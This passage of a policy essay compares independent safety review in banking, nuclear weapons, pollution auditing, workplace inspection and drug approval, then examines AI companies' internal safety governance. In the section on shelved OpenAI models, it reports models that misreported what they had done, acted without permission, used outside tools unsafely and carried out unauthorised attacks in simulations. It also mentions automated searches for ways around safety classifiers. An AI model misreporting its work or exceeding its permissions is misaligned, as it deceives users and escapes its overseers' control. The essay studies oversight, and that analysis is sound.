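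The evidence that supervisors acted too slowly is stronger than the evidence about why. The Federal Reserve released confidential examination records with the review, so outsiders could check much of the chronology. Congress's auditor also concluded that April that supervisors had failed to escalate their concerns in time. But Barr had a reason to favour an explanation that blamed policies from before his time, and his predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that explanation.

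Unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who failed to recognise what the signs meant, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had recognised several of the bank's main weaknesses, so a deadline for action would probably have helped them more than wider access. For example, a serious warning could lead to a binding order after six months unless a senior official explained in writing why the bank should have longer. Such a rule would make delay harder, but examiners might then hesitate to issue serious warnings.

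In November 2025, the Federal Reserve published principles that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to procedures and documents. Interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank was material, so this approach could have led examiners to put more effort into examining it. But poor procedures were also an early sign that managers had lost control of the fast-growing bank, and examiners who give procedures less attention may notice such signs later.

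### A board that can only advise

The Energy Department owns America's nuclear weapons plants and also regulates their nuclear safety. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an independent check. The board has up to five members and its own technical staff, some of whom work permanently at the weapons sites. It cannot fine the department or close a plant.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can send the Energy Secretary a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. Congress and the public can then judge the reasons for any rejection. By contrast, an agency sponsoring a space nuclear launch under NSPM-20 can receive critical findings without having to publish them or its reply.

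The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs access to information and facilities to advise the Energy Department, which restricted that access in May 2018 with Order 140.1. The order let officials withhold some documents while a decision was still under discussion, and it excluded some facilities that the department considered less hazardous. It also interpreted the board's duty to protect the public as covering people outside the sites but not the workers inside. The department said the order was meant to clarify responsibilities. The board objected that it conflicted with the law and held public hearings on it.

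The board could not overrule the department, so the dispute continued until December 2019, when Congress amended the law to strengthen the board's right of access and confirm that its work covered workers' safety. The department revised its order in 2020. The board had spent about two years defending a right of access it already held by statute. An outside evaluator working under a contract would be in a weaker position.

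### Accidents that did not happen

Investigators studied Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank closely because something had gone badly wrong. Successful inspections leave much less evidence, so a history of famous failures makes inspectors look worse than they are. If a resident inspector notices a worn valve and the plant replaces it, the inspection report may mention the valve in a paragraph. Nobody will know whether the valve would have failed, or whether a plant employee would have noticed the wear a week later.

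A long period without accidents cannot show whether independent review prevents them, because plants also have backup equipment, trained operators and owners who do not want to lose a reactor. For very rare accidents, the record may provide almost no evidence about the risk. Suppose the true chance that a nuclear launch exposes someone to more than 25 rem is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit in the guideline. There would still be about a 98% chance of completing 24 missions without such an exposure. Officials therefore have to rely on the safety analysis to judge whether the guideline is being met, so it matters that the new review board does not do its own analysis.

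Observers can learn more by following a warning from the person who first noticed the problem to the official who could act on it, measuring how long each step took and whether the decision changed. They can also count the faults that inspectors found before the company did. If that number falls, the plant may have become safer or the inspectors may have become less observant. A second team could check which by inspecting the same equipment without seeing the first team's findings.

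Even then, the number of faults would not show how much inspection reduces accidents. Measuring that requires comparing similar plants with fewer inspectors or none, and every operating American nuclear power plant has resident inspectors. Bank supervision varies more in intensity, so economists have been able to compare closely supervised banks with others.

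## Experiments and statistical studies of inspectors and auditors

The most reliable way to compare different kinds of review is to assign plants or banks to them by lottery. If chance decides which plants get a new kind of auditor, the plants with and without one should start out similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the auditor. Economists have used lotteries to study pollution auditors and inspectors. To study bank examiners and drug reviewers, they have relied on legal timetables that determine who does a review or how long it should take.

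### Auditors who work for the polluter

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants that could pollute heavily must file a yearly report by an outside auditor. The High Court introduced the system in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The formal safeguards look strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate.

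Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the usual price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

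The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at some of the plants. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors had made up a passing number instead of taking a measurement.

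Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit. Kofman and Lawarree's model assumed that external auditors never collude with the company, but auditors in Gujarat routinely did, despite the threat of losing their certificates.

### Four changes to the audit market

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 a lottery put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the rest stayed under the old ones.

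Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to accept the assignment, so it could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The researchers paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool they had raised, so the fee did not depend on pleasing the plant. It was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

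Engineers from independent colleges also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which plants the engineers would visit. The colleges were not competing with the auditors for work, because they belonged to a different class of auditor that could not audit these plants.

In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

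False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 of every 100 readings to between five and six. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at these plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

One possible explanation is that the new scheme attracted more honest firms. But some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. (When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with the engineers', the difference pointed the same way but could have been chance.)

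About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit.

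The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit therefore gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up, but a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face either penalty.

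The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine, though, because the plants had a history of violations. They also estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but called these estimates "far from definitive".

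### Which change made auditors honest

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the central pool from that of random assignment or the rechecks. Testing each change alone would have required many more plants.

Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail if made alone. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. Rechecks would be a weak deterrent if plants kept rewarding lenient auditors with more work. Even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

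The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no jump. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

The evidence about the rechecks is more tentative. Near the end of the experiment, engineers began making unannounced visits to plants still under the old rules. Auditors then reported more accurately at these plants if one of their clients had recently been rechecked, presumably because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

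Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the Gujarat result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost 26,000 more, so an auditor who started taking measurements would not usually have made a bigger profit. The result is therefore not evidence for a reform that pays reviewers from a central pool but lets the company choose them and leaves their work unchecked.

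The experiment also lasted only two years, and the authors acknowledge that the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for that day.

### Random inspections and targeted ones

Government inspectors do not depend on the inspected company for their next contract, but their visits may still achieve little. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked.

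Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no effect on jobs or wages and no harm to sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. The injury data came from the workers' compensation system (HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*), so the result does not depend on the inspectors' records. An employer could have discouraged claims after an inspection, making the workplace look safer than it was, but an injured worker with medical bills has a strong reason to file a claim.

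Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports the researchers' estimate that similar inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion. This estimate assumes that inspectors elsewhere would do as well as California's. The finding that inspections reduced injuries at the California workplaces studied is much better supported.

More inspections do not always help. Alongside the audit experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the same kind of regulator in India to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for pollution violations, but the regulator did not find a larger number of extreme polluters, meaning plants that emit at least five times the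 limit.

The regulator already had a good idea of where to look. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a simulated model of how plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little. The regulator's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have made its choices more useful.

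The Indian and Californian results are compatible. The California study compared workplaces selected for inspection with workplaces that were not, while the Indian experiment added random visits to an existing programme that already concentrated on the worst plants. A first visit to a neglected site may do much more good than another visit to a site of no particular concern.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

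Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a timetable set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors. Because the timetable determines who examines a bank next, a difference between their ratings of the same bank probably reflects the examiners more than the bank.

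Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. When it was the federal supervisors' turn to examine them, banks also reported worse loans, lower profits relative to assets, and more capital to absorb losses. The rules were the same throughout, so a bank's reported condition depended partly on which supervisor was examining it.

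A tougher examiner is not necessarily right, because supervisors can be too harsh. But Agarwal and colleagues linked more lenient state supervision to more bank failures and lower repayment of government assistance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings because the rotation does not determine which states have lenient supervisors, and those states may have had weaker economies.

State supervisors seem to have been lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy, and to some extent because they had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. An earlier version by Agarwal and colleagues (2012) had named regulatory capture as a partial explanation, so the explanation changed between versions. One of the researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Agarwal and colleagues,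 2013), part of the federal system that the comparison favors. That is a reason to examine the interpretation closely, though the researchers had no control over the rotation, which was set by law.

The study does not show whether alternating supervisors work better than a single one. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes an argument that banks confide more in the friendlier state examiner because the federal one is strict, so the two examiners together learn more than either would alone. But having two supervisors can delay action. SIEPR cites a congressional investigation that found poor coordination between two federal agencies had worsened Washington Mutual's 2008 failure.

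### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Reviewers who are honest and well paid may still run out of time. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in exchange for promising faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

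In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. They counted drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons or that received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

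The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Four months later the authors published a correction, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarised. The corrected rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for 226 others. Daniel Carpenter, the lead author, admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many.

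Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors matter a lot. The two sides may not have agreed on which approvals were close to a deadline. A senior FDA official claimed that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*), but in the corrected data only 88 of 314 were.

The drugs close to the deadline were not a random selection either. Reviewers may need all the available time for a drug with worrying or ambiguous test results, and such a drug would be more likely to cause problems later however long the review took. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, also pointed out that the agency could refuse approval if it had doubts. Carpenter replied that the deadlines were a proxy for pressure to approve (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

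*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up with a longer sample, again found more safety problems after approvals made just before a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues suggested that reviewers might cut short the last stage of work, when they settle the label warnings and risk-management plans. They also explained why an agency might accept worse decisions to meet a deadline. A missed deadline is obvious at once and may hurt the agency's budget, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light and is hard to measure.

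In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that this study contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations. After they corrected the data and allowed for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics had an interest in the answer too. Harm from these deadlines remains plausible but unproven.

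Another study looked at the informal rush to approve drugs at the end of a month or year. The end of a month is less related to how difficult a drug is to review than a deadline set by its application date, so the comparison is somewhat fairer. In an account published by the Cato Institute, the researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, a range so wide that the toll remains very uncertain.

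### How to pay, assign and check a reviewer

These studies do not support causal claims equally well.

| Subject | What created the comparison | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors | A lottery among plants | Four changes came together |
| Workplace inspections | Random selection by the agency | The uninspected firms came from matching |
| Extra pollution inspections | A lottery for the extra visits | The value of discretion comes from a model |
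| Bank supervisors | A rotation fixed by law | A tougher rating may not be a more accurate one |
| Drug deadlines | The date of approval | Harder cases may take longer |

A central pool of money is meant to stop companies from rewarding favourable reports. The drug companies' fees show a limit to this protection. No single company could withhold its fee to punish the FDA for a rejection, but the industry obtained faster reviews as part of the agreement that created the fees. When an industry funds its reviewers, someone else should therefore set the terms of the review. The bank study points to a source of leniency other than money. A state supervisor who worries about local businesses losing their bank may be lenient even with no prospect of personal gain.

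Random assignment helped in the Indian experiment that applied it to auditors, because companies could no longer choose lenient ones. It achieved little in the experiment that used it to pick which plants to inspect, because it ignored what inspectors already knew about where the danger was. A regulator could assign reviewers at random, let them concentrate on the sites or tests that worry them most, and keep a few random visits to find out where their suspicions are wrong. It could also narrow the list first and then choose from it at random. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial of a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate.

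Random assignment also requires enough qualified reviewers. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and an auditor needed only about three days a year at each plant. If reviewers need months to learn a complicated system, reassigning them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such reviews, including financial audits.

Rechecks have better support than the other changes in Gujarat, though that support does not come from the lottery itself. Repeating only a fifth of the readings was enough, because auditors could not tell which ones would be repeated. Alternating bank supervisors provide a looser check. Each can see how the other rated the bank, but when they disagree, no independent measurement shows which was right.

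The evidence on time pressure is the weakest of the four, although the argument for worrying about it is sound. The Cato Institute article proposes spreading approvals more evenly over the year and creating a "holding tank", where some drugs approved in a busy period would get another review before final clearance. A deadline to approve or reject a product puts pressure on reviewers to stop looking for problems, but a deadline to act on a warning pushes regulators to deal with problems they have already found. The second kind could have helped Silicon Valley Bank's examiners.

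### Rare accidents and dangers that nobody can measure

Pollution and workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure the effect of inspections, but the effect on rare accidents is much harder to detect. Suppose that inspection halved the risk of an accident that would otherwise happen at one plant in 1,000 each year. With 409 inspected plants and 409 others, as in the California study, researchers would need more than a century of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could count minor faults instead, but inspections that prevent cuts and falls may not prevent explosions.

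The rechecks in Gujarat also depended on an agreed way to measure the danger. Two people with the same equipment could sample the same pipe ten days apart and compare their readings with a legal limit. If two experts disagree about whether a safety argument for a new reactor or AI model is convincing, a third adds only another opinion. A bonus for accuracy could then do harm, because it would reward reviewers for agreeing with one another. They would have a reason to guess what the others will say and keep unusual worries to themselves.

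Honest reports reduced pollution partly because the dirtiest plants were able to pollute less and expected severe penalties if they did not. A company that receives an honest warning about a poorly understood danger may not know how to remove the danger. Its regulator may not know when to impose a penalty if no rule defines how much danger is allowed.

Some parts of a review have a right answer, even for a new technology. A second assessor can check whether the company ran the test it reported, whether it tested the version it plans to release, and whether repeating the test gives a similar result. The lessons from Gujarat about assignment, pay and rechecks should apply best to these tasks.

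Where a review has no known right answer, planted flaws could supply one, and a regulator could pay reviewers for the flaws they find as well as count those they miss. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman on this kind of contract, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They used rechecks instead, because pollution already varies enough to expose an auditor who does not measure it. Planted flaws would reward reviewers only for finding the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of, which may not include the kind that causes an accident.

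## Internal safety review in AI companies

When nobody can measure a danger precisely, a release decision depends on judgement, and at AI companies most of that judgement comes from the company's own staff. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers, the published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

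AI companies divide internal safety review in different ways. Amazon's framework places it at the programme level, where the development team adds safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. At OpenAI, a central group must approve the company's account of how its models could cause severe harm. At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks, and the chief executive and one designated officer decide what to do about them.

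Nine of the 12 frameworks contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These are written promises, and whether a company acts on them depends on who judges that a model meets a condition and what that person would lose by halting.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its framework as version 3 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main safety document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company makes its case about how large the risks from its models are and whether the benefits justify them.

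At Anthropic, the company's specialists assess the risks and write a report. Other staff then check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. The board normally hears of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that Anthropic created to help choose its directors.

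Anthropic's officer looks less independent than a NASA technical authority. The officer carries out the company's policy, proposes changes to it and approves decisions under it. The policy gives the officer no separate reporting line and does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but places no such limit on the officer and the chief executive, who make the decisions.

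Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted one. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and take complaints about the officer to a board member. A misleading report would be hard to get past 200 informed readers, although each may assume that a colleague has checked the difficult part, as the Genesis spacecraft's many reviewers perhaps did.

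Anthropic's risk reports do not coincide with its releases, but it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next risk report must then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Outsiders may therefore learn of a risky internal use only after it has begun.

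External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model above Anthropic's highest threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. METR has reviewed some reports voluntarily.

### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. The pledge left some room for judgement. By 2025, the policy allowed for the possibility that the safeguards for a more dangerous class of model would not be ready, in which case the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

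Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It now promises to delay development or release only for what it calls "highly capable" models, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
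- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" a pause. The threshold for "highly capable" is met if AI could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, calls this a very high bar. A model could be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a known biological weapon, without triggering either promise.

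Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons for rewriting the policy. Tests were less decisive than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that the highest standard of protection for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

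The most important reason is that if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic claims that a delay would therefore hurt the public as well as the company. This could be true, but every leading developer can say the same about its rivals, and if all of them act on it, none will stop. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

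The policy has a safeguard against this argument. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the decision to people further from the product when the company has the strongest reason to excuse itself. However, the executives who want to go ahead also help judge how large a role the comparison played.

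Anthropic also controls the rules, much as the shuttle programme controlled its own waivers. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. These changes are easier to scrutinise than the shuttle waivers because Anthropic publishes each one with its reasons, and some have strengthened oversight. But in May 2025, just as it first had to meet the security standard for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued, perhaps rightly, that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks those safeguards were meant to address.

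### What Anthropic has done

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The admission suggests that someone was checking compliance, but the company that broke the rule also assessed the risk and relaxed the rule. The present policy adds a roughly annual third-party review, which examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were sound.

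Anthropic also credits the policy with the development of classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a related goal in October 2026, three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around these classifiers and matches everything that the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme had found. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, but the target was at least measurable.

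By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

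Anthropic's leaders were willing to announce an expensive delay to new shareholders 11 days after the company went public. But the July policy probably did not require the delay. Amodei described leading American companies as often only a few months apart, which is hardly clear evidence that no competitor is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI development should slow down but still called stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. The delay is therefore good evidence of the present leadership's intentions, but it does little to show that the policy would restrain leaders who wanted to continue.

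### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities. The company promises not to deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind these thresholds and advises on whether the safeguards are adequate.

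OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's internal safety group. Like NASA's safety office in 2006, the group can object but has no veto. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, recommends in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that leadership lose the power to overrule the group. It also recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

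In September 2024 OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee an independent committee that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had belonged to an earlier version of the committee but left.

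The committee gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring. Her conditions kept the committee under the non-profit that controls the company. They also confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This partly answers the main objection to Caputo's proposal, because a state official has grounds to object if OpenAI withdraws the committee's powers.

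However, the committee's members are OpenAI directors, and they rely on the company's staff to report test results. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore regard its power to stop a release as unproven.

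### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

*Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, describes the tests in the most detail. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described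 a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at obstacles. The new model was less "lazy", but its persistence may have made it more likely to overstep.

OpenAI's own tests clearly led it to cancel the planned release of Astra 6.1, but who made the decision is much less clear. Rai and Reporter.gr attribute it to OpenAI as a whole, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it "seemingly unilateral". The Safety Advisory Group may have objected and persuaded the leadership, the board's committee may have ordered the company to stop, or managers may have dropped the model before either body had to rule.

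The lesson of this case depends on who made the decision. If Altman accepted his advisers' view, the case shows that advice can be enough when the chief executive is willing to listen. If the committee overruled him, its stop authority worked against the person it was meant to restrain. Publishing who made the decision and when would settle the question without revealing anything about the model's design.

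Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the cancellation. But releasing the model also carried commercial risks, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the previous week, and others were due soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It is easier to cancel a model when customers already have a similar one. A harder test of internal review would be whether a company cancels a flagship model that has no substitute when a rival is about to launch.

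GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also overstepped its limits in tests. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's threshold for release therefore seems to fall between two models with similar faults, and the company has not justified placing it there.

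The decision also applied only to public release. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a standard that applies mainly to released products protects customers better than it protects other companies on the internet. OpenAI had temporarily halted the training of some advanced models that same week, which addresses the danger to those companies more directly.

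### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A reviewer who finds a serious fault may not know whom to ask to halt a deployment, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone refused such a request.

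Microsoft's framework sets conditions for halting both development and deployment. The company once shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with OpenAI. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used the model, then confirmed that it had run a small test before the board's review.

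The test was small and the board later approved it, but it shows how a company can bypass a reviewer without challenging it. The board could review only what the two companies brought to it, just as the FAA could review only the changes to MCAS that Boeing disclosed. A joint board also needs someone at each company to recognise that a limited trial counts as a release.

### Scoring the written promises

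*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with the passages they relied on, so a company that disagrees can show where it thinks the score is wrong.

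Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the immaturity of the science does little to excuse the low governance scores.

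Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for having internal auditors, staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. In banks, internal auditors usually report to the board, so that the managers they check do not control them. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. METR had counted all 12 frameworks as containing something on accountability, but it was looking for stated intentions, many of which have little substance.

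The scores measure companies' written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this study, so another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which weakened the pledge to pause but added risk reports and outside reviews.

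For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey responses from the five companies that replied. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
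| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
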